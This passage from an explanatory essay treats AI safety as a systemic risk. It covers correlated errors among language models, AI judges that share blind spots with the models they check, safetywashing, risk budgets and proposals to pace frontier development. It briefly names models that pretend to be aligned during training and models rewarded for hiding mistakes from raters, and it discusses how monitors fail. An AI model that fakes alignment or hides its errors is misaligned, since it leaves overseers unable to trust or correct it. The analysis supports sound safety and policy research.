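Each failure can also do more damage when many happen together. If one hospital loses its scheduling system, nearby hospitals can take some of its patients, but not if their systems have failed too. Like the common shock in the finance model, a shared failure doesn't average out across deployments.

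### One model or many

Computer scientists call reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that plants one crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) explains, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, they all make the same errors, so welfare can fall even if the algorithm is better than any alternative each of them has.

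Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of everyone using one algorithm, mainly using the example of hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will go without one however many algorithms the employers use. This argument doesn't apply to safety failures, because their total isn't fixed. But Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that problems such as discrimination may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses one algorithm. Similarly, a developer that finds a flaw in a shared model in time can protect every deployment with a single repair.

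Using several models, or several layers of protection, helps only if they fail in different circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the system fails 10% of the time, just as it would with one technique.

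Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and asked which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. Training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all take few resources to add to current models, and they shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. Two other techniques, having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge and adjusting a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, had largely complementary weaknesses.

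This analysis is exploratory and based on argument rather than tests. It also leaves out monitors and evaluations, though Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques it covers.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to the same questions, using 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. When both models in a pair answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which offered more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

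Models from the same company agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If this continues, a customer who switches between the best models will get less variety than they might expect from the number of companies.

Later studies found similar overlap in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on estimation questions, using measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. In that study, errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family than among other models.

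Taking a majority vote among models is less useful when they make the same errors. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

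One explanation is that some questions are simply hard. Two students who never copy from each other will still tend to fail the same difficult questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed both leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(*aθ* + *d*).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Allowing questions to differ in difficulty reduced the unexplained correlation between models a great deal, and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

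But the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model gets a question wrong because of the same blind spot, this method counts the question as hard, and the shared error disappears from the results. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared when they added models from other companies.

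The results from the first leaderboard could mean either that the models were independent or that they were all too similar for the test to work. On the second leaderboard, some shared error remained, and it seemed to vary with who had built the models rather than with the subject of the questions.

A shared failure can harm people whether it comes from similar training or from a case that is hard for every model, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Companies could remove shared blind spots by training their models in more varied ways, but this would help less with inherently difficult cases.

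### When the checker shares the blind spot

Many safety tools use one AI model to check another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

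To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues compared how often two models agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because similar models were often more accurate, but the bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. The researchers didn't show that similarity caused the higher scores, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without also making it worse.

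*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), a study of two AI agents that triaged cases, gives an idea of how much protection a checker provides when it is similar to the system it checks. Each agent was wrong in about 20% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. When the first agent was wrong, the second was also wrong 69% of the time.

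If a developer used the second agent to check the first, it would catch 31% of errors, not the 80% that its overall accuracy suggests. Deployment growth of about 1.4-fold would then cancel the gain, whereas at 80% it would take fivefold growth. Using disagreement between the agents as a warning would not help much either, because they agreed in 90.6% of the cases where the system dangerously underestimated the risk.

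A different model can still be a better checker than another copy of the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), repeated reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of the problems they found, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Some of that difference may be because some models find more problems than others.

### From test questions to real deployments

These studies show that different models don't fail independently, but they don't show how likely a mass failure is. Every model in a test gets the same question, while real deployments do different work, so a shared flaw may cause one failure in March and another in June, and the developer can repair it after the first. Many deployments fail at once only if something triggers the flaw in all of them, such as a faulty update or a news event that leads millions of people to make the same unusual request.

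Most of the tests also used multiple-choice questions, and a wrong answer about law or history is not a safety failure. A model can also do something dangerous while interpreting the task correctly. None of these studies measured how often a monitor and the system it monitors fail together in everyday use, which is the figure developers would need most.

Medicine has a similar gap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes checking whether doctors and AI systems make errors on the same patients, but doesn't measure that overlap in a working clinic. It reports that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI and that, to its authors' knowledge, no reporting standard for clinical AI requires such a check. A human reviewer may therefore also fail on some of the cases that a system gets wrong.

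### Problems that leaders can see

A tool may leave a risk untouched because nobody in charge knows that the risk exists. In the LessWrong forum post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that this can make some safety work harmful. A problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow deployment while such a problem seems unsolved. At most companies, the risk of AI helping terrorists build biological weapons is legible. An "illegible" problem is obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may deploy without solving it.

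Wei Dai argues that solving a safety problem that leaders already understand removes a barrier to deployment and leaves less time to work on the problems they don't understand. Dai concludes that solving the understood problems has little value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and may even increase the risk. Explaining one of the other problems clearly to leaders would be almost as good as solving it, because they would then wait for a solution before deploying.

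Suppose leaders will release a powerful system as soon as researchers solve a visible problem, which would normally take four years. A hidden problem would carry a 4% chance of catastrophe if they released the system today, but research halves that chance every two years, so it would be 1% after four years. If extra effort solves the visible problem in two years, the leaders release the system when the chance is 2%, so the extra effort doubles the risk.

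Many commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if it had a 20% chance of a catastrophic safety problem.

Suppose the leaders in the example would release the system after two years even if nobody had solved the visible problem, which carries its own 10% chance of catastrophe. The extra effort then cuts the total chance of catastrophe from about 12% to 2%.

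Wei Dai replied that the argument could be restated to cover only problems that are likely to delay deployment. The logic would still hold, but the argument would apply to fewer problems. The 2026 delays at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that dangerous hacking ability is one of the problems likely to delay deployment, but other visible problems may not. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that poor written guidance for a model's behavior would lead Anthropic to slow development, so improving that guidance would make the model safer without bringing its release forward.

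Problems may also not divide neatly into visible and hidden. If leaders already half understand a problem, researchers may make it clearer by trying to solve it. Failed attempts can be informative too, since a defense that keeps failing is a reason for caution. The commenter who doubted that Anthropic would slow down also argued that the best time to work on a danger may be when it has just become visible, because researchers can then study it in real systems.

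Work on a visible problem can also prepare researchers for a hidden one. Wei Dai attributes this reply to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human ratings. Researchers may need to learn how to align today's models before they can work out how to align much more capable ones. Wei Dai would then ask whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

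One commenter sympathetic to the conclusion raised a different concern, that solving visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. The main example was training on human ratings, which could, for instance, reward a model for hiding its mistakes from its raters. If so, safety work could do harm even if it never changed a release date.

### Safety measures that only postpone failure

The rock-climber argument in *AI Safety* goes further, since it applies even when everyone understands the risk. It has four premises:

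1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect the AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

A "failure" here means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The paper presents the argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and leaves readers to decide which premise to reject.

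A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the first premise. Suppose an AI system grows more powerful every year, and people stop using it after its first failure, which does damage equal to the number of years it has been growing. The table compares a system that grows until it fails with one that people retire after ten years if it has not failed by then.

| Annual chance of failure | Expected damage if growth never stops | Expected damage if people retire it after ten years |
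|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 |

If growth never stops, every safety improvement increases the expected damage, as the argument predicts. If people retire the system after ten years, moderate improvements still increase it, but large ones reduce it because the system will probably not fail before then. This resembles the valley in Trammell's model with a limit on capability, although here nobody changes their behavior in response to the safety measures.

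The philosophers defend the first premise by arguing that safety can't keep up with growing power. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect control gets harder as power grows, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to doubt that any safeguard will be perfect, but they don't make failure certain. People could stop building more powerful systems, and the philosophers acknowledge that we might choose not to build extremely powerful AI.

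The second premise fails if safety measures also limit the damage. The philosophers accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because the handles help the climber get higher but also let her slow her fall. Staged access and rollback could work similarly for AI. But the philosophers expect such measures to do little against a final catastrophe, because some harm is irreversible.

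The argument also involves judging safety measures only by the first failure. The paper gives a counterexample in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the town the first target, so the first attack is much larger, but fewer people die in total. Preventing small AI failures could be worthwhile for the same reason.

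The philosophers reply that preventing early failures could also bring the final one closer. If AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, which would speed up the development of dangerous systems. That would be risk compensation by investors, and it could happen even if developers became no less cautious.

### Evaluations that reassure or alarm

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous flaw. It runs a test that detects 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The chance of a flaw falls to about 1.2% if the model passes and rises to 67% if it fails.

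If the developer interprets the test correctly, its estimate averaged over both results is still 10%, so the test can't be reassuring on average. The effect on deployment depends on what the developer would have done without the test. If it would have released the model anyway, the test can only stop a release, as OpenAI's alignment tests did for GPT-6.1 Astra. If it would have held the model back, the test can only lead to a release, and about 1% of such models would be both flawed and released.

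A test is more dangerous when it misses flaws that the developer expects it to catch. If it detects only half of flawed models, a model that passes has a 5.5% chance of being flawed, but the developer believes the chance is 1.2%. An AI judge could miss flaws in this way if it resembles the model it evaluates.

A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined results from knowledge and reasoning tests into a single capability score for each of dozens of models, then compared it with the models' safety scores. Scores on many safety benchmarks mostly rose with capability. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 79% with capability and 80% with the computing power used in training. By comparison, the capability tests had an average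 correlation of 67.5% with one another.

A company could therefore train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its "safety" score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The higher score might also reassure the company itself, even though the model had become able to do more harm.

That finding comes from models and benchmarks from 2024. By 2026, scores on at least some of the tests that developers used in release decisions did not rise with every new model. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two of them. Other results are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra refused far more requests for help with hacking than an earlier model, but it was also more capable, and comparing two models can't show how much of the improvement came from safety work. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report how closely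 its scores correlate with capability.

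## Rules that limit total risk

A developer can test every model carefully and still add to total risk by deploying those models much more widely. Hedging creates the same problem in the finance model, but insurance among experts always improves welfare there if regulation also keeps their buffers adequate. AI safety tools may need to be paired with a similar rule.

### Buffers for a whole sector

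Brunnermeier and Sannikov favor "macroprudential" rules, which protect the whole financial system rather than just individual firms. For example, limits on dividends and bonuses should depend mainly on the combined net worth of all financial firms. If a bank with plenty of capital pays out its profits while other banks are short of capital, it has less money to buy the assets they have to sell, which can weaken the system.

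They also favor countercyclical rules, which make firms build buffers in good times and let them use those buffers in bad times. A fixed capital requirement, by contrast, hardly changes firms' behavior in a boom, when they meet it easily, but can force them to sell assets in a crisis.

Such rules are hard to design. In the paper's numerical experiments, crude caps on leverage often reduced welfare, partly because less productive households ended up with more of the capital. Small limits on payouts helped slightly, but large ones did harm. Payout limits also made crises rarer but more severe, because capital was more expensive in good times and its price had further to fall.

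Insurance against only the worst crises worked better when the volatility of common shocks was 0.1%. Topping up experts' wealth on the brink of collapse then greatly improved welfare at little cost to households. At a volatility of 1%, it raised the steady-state price of capital only from 1.111 to 1.117, compared with 1.2 in an economy without financial frictions, and a partial rescue would not have removed the instability.

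A macroprudential approach to AI would consider all developers together. If several use similar models, even a developer with an excellent review team makes a shared failure larger by expanding. As with leverage caps, a cap on one careful developer could send its customers to a careless one.

### What current frameworks measure

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mainly sets thresholds for individual models. It describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A thousand incidents that cost $5 million each would cause $5 billion in losses, but none would reach the $1 billion figure. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it judges residual risk, but the framework sets no numerical limit on total risk.

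For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to reassessing the risk and updating its report if a model's use, or its integration into the company's systems, materially increases risk. The framework doesn't specify a number of users or tasks, so OpenAI has to notice when growth in use raises risk and decide whether the increase is material.

The company also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it sees no need for an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A model's use could therefore grow twentyfold without leading to an updated report.

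OpenAI uses these procedures to comply with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. As OpenAI applies the code, the assessments and reports cover individual models. OpenAI skips the six-monthly update if a model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the code. A model that is as safe as another can still do more total harm if more people use it.

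Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to measuring total risk. Since February 2026, it has called for Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 distinguishes between harm from the company's own use of its models and harm from customers' use.

But reporting total risk doesn't limit it. The policy still has capability thresholds, such as AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In its summaries of revisions to the policy, Anthropic mentions extra updates on the risks of individual models, but no trigger based on growth in use. Outsiders can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that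 those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### A risk budget

A regulator could limit total risk by giving each developer a risk budget. If a developer may cause at most *B* expected incidents a year and performs *N* tasks, the risk of each task can be no more than *B*/*N*. With a budget of 1,000 incidents, a developer that performs 10 million tasks must keep the risk of each task at or below 1 in 10,000. If it performs 200 million tasks, the limit falls to 1 in 200,000. A tool that cuts the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would let the developer grow from 10 million tasks to at most 100 million.

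A fixed budget could be an expensive way to prevent ordinary harm. If each task is worth $1 and each incident does $5,000 of damage, as before, stopping at 100 million tasks instead of 200 million would prevent $5 million of harm but give up $100 million of benefits. Charging the developer $5,000 per incident would be better, because the developer could keep expanding as long as the extra tasks were worth more than the harm. A fixed budget makes more sense for irreversible harm, because payment can't undo it.

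Catastrophic harm is the hardest kind to measure. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance of catastrophe is below one in ten billion per task, a regulator would need to see about 30 billion tasks without one. In practice, it would have to rely on tests, which can be wrong. If tests show that a tool removes 90% of ordinary incidents when it removes only half, a developer already at its budget of 1,000 incidents could expand tenfold, appear to stay within budget, and actually cause 5,000.

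A budget for one developer can also push users to its rivals. If the 100 million tasks that the developer turns away go to a rival with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per task, they cause 10,000 incidents instead of the 1,000 they would have caused at the first developer. The regulator could instead set one budget for the whole industry and divide it into permits that developers can trade, as some countries do for carbon emissions. Safer developers would need fewer permits per task, so they could charge less. But the regulator would struggle to collect permits from people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

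### Staged access and spare reviewers

Staged access caps use at each stage, which prevents a developer from going straight from a good test result to a worldwide release. Suppose a developer allows one million tasks, checks the results, and then allows ten million. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks would occur about ten times in the first stage. A failure that happens once in ten million tasks would probably not occur in that stage, but it would occur about 20 times a year if the system handled 200 million tasks a year.

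The cap also limits how many deployments a shared failure can affect while the model is new. But everyone outside the first group has to wait for the model's benefits. A first stage without failures can also create false confidence, because it may be too small to reveal rare failures or too short to include the event that triggers a shared failure.

Reserved review capacity is the closest equivalent to a bank's capital buffer. In the earlier example, a developer whose team could check 1,000 alerts a day expanded from 5 million to 20 million daily tasks, so a hidden flaw created a backlog of 200 days instead of 50. A rule could require enough reviewers to clear such a backlog within 50 days. The developer would then have to be able to check 4,000 alerts a day or stay at 5 million tasks. It could not expand with the same team just because everyday alerts had fallen.

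On a normal day, three quarters of that capacity would be spare. The reviewers could test models in the meantime, but the developer would still have to pay them, and rivals without the rule could charge less. The developer must be free to use the reserve in an emergency, as with countercyclical capital rules. Counting reviewers is also not enough, because people can become inattentive, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

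### Slowing the frontier

A developer could follow all these rules and still use each new model to build a more capable one faster. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Amodei followed with an outline for legislation in November.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. These measures would bring perceived risk closer to actual risk, but a good result could still encourage a developer to expand. The government could also block releases, internal training and internal use that posed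 an unacceptable risk to the public.

Another proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version. Under either, a company couldn't immediately use a new model to speed up its research, even if it was confident in the model.

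Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland have estimated the effect on later milestones. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research, per Lifland | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work, per Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, per Gould and Bostock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
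| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months* | About 3.5–5 months* | 126 days |

*Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other, even though they roughly agree. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to significantly more capable models, developers could try to avoid it by improving their models in small steps.

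According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei hoped slowing down could provide an extra year or two, which these waiting periods would not. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow to 85 when it needs to stop.

Even short delays have drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and slower AI progress could postpone other cures. A developer that waits alone may also lose its lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities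 by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about another way to set the pace, which is to block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Like the companies' own release gates, this rule could prevent reckless expansion but not risk compensation.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A better monitor would not loosen such a cap. But the cap would also slow harmless research, and it would restrict companies less as they learned to do more with each chip.

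Limits in one country could help developers elsewhere catch up. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American limits would slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have less capable American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. America's lead is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary.

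For the United States, Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### When weak regulation backfires

Regulators also have to decide which companies a rule should cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree on how to share the revenue, and the generalist chooses how safe and capable to make the model. The specialist can then improve it before it reaches customers.

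A weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. The generalist would otherwise invest in safety because a safer product earns more. Under the rule, the generalist can save money by doing less, because the specialist must still reach the legal minimum.

As a simplified example, suppose each company earns $1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and its cost in dollars is the square of the number of units it adds. The revenue split is fixed, and performance plays no role.

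| Minimum safety required | Safety the generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | $0.90 | $0.09 |
| 0.6 for the generalist, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | $0.84 | $0.84 |

The weak rule lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.9. The specialist does all the safety work but stays in business because it still makes a small profit. A stricter minimum of 1.2 for the specialist alone would raise safety, but the generalist would add only enough to keep the specialist in business at zero profit.

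When the rules cover both companies, safety improves and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each benefits from the other's investment, but without a law that commits them both, neither could rely on the other to invest that much.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated one generalist and three specialists, using a version of their model that includes performance as well as safety. A rule for the specialists alone reduced the safety of two of the three products, and the combined safety of all three. A rule for the generalist alone slightly improved the safety of all three. Rules for both kept that improvement, made the least safe product even safer, and avoided the backfiring effect. In the version of the model that includes only safety, the backfiring effect occurs in a wide range of cases, as long as, without regulation, the generalist would have invested something in safety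 and the specialist would have made a profit.

This effect is crowding out rather than risk compensation. The model includes the safety of each product but not how many people use it, so total risk could still grow under well-placed minimum standards.
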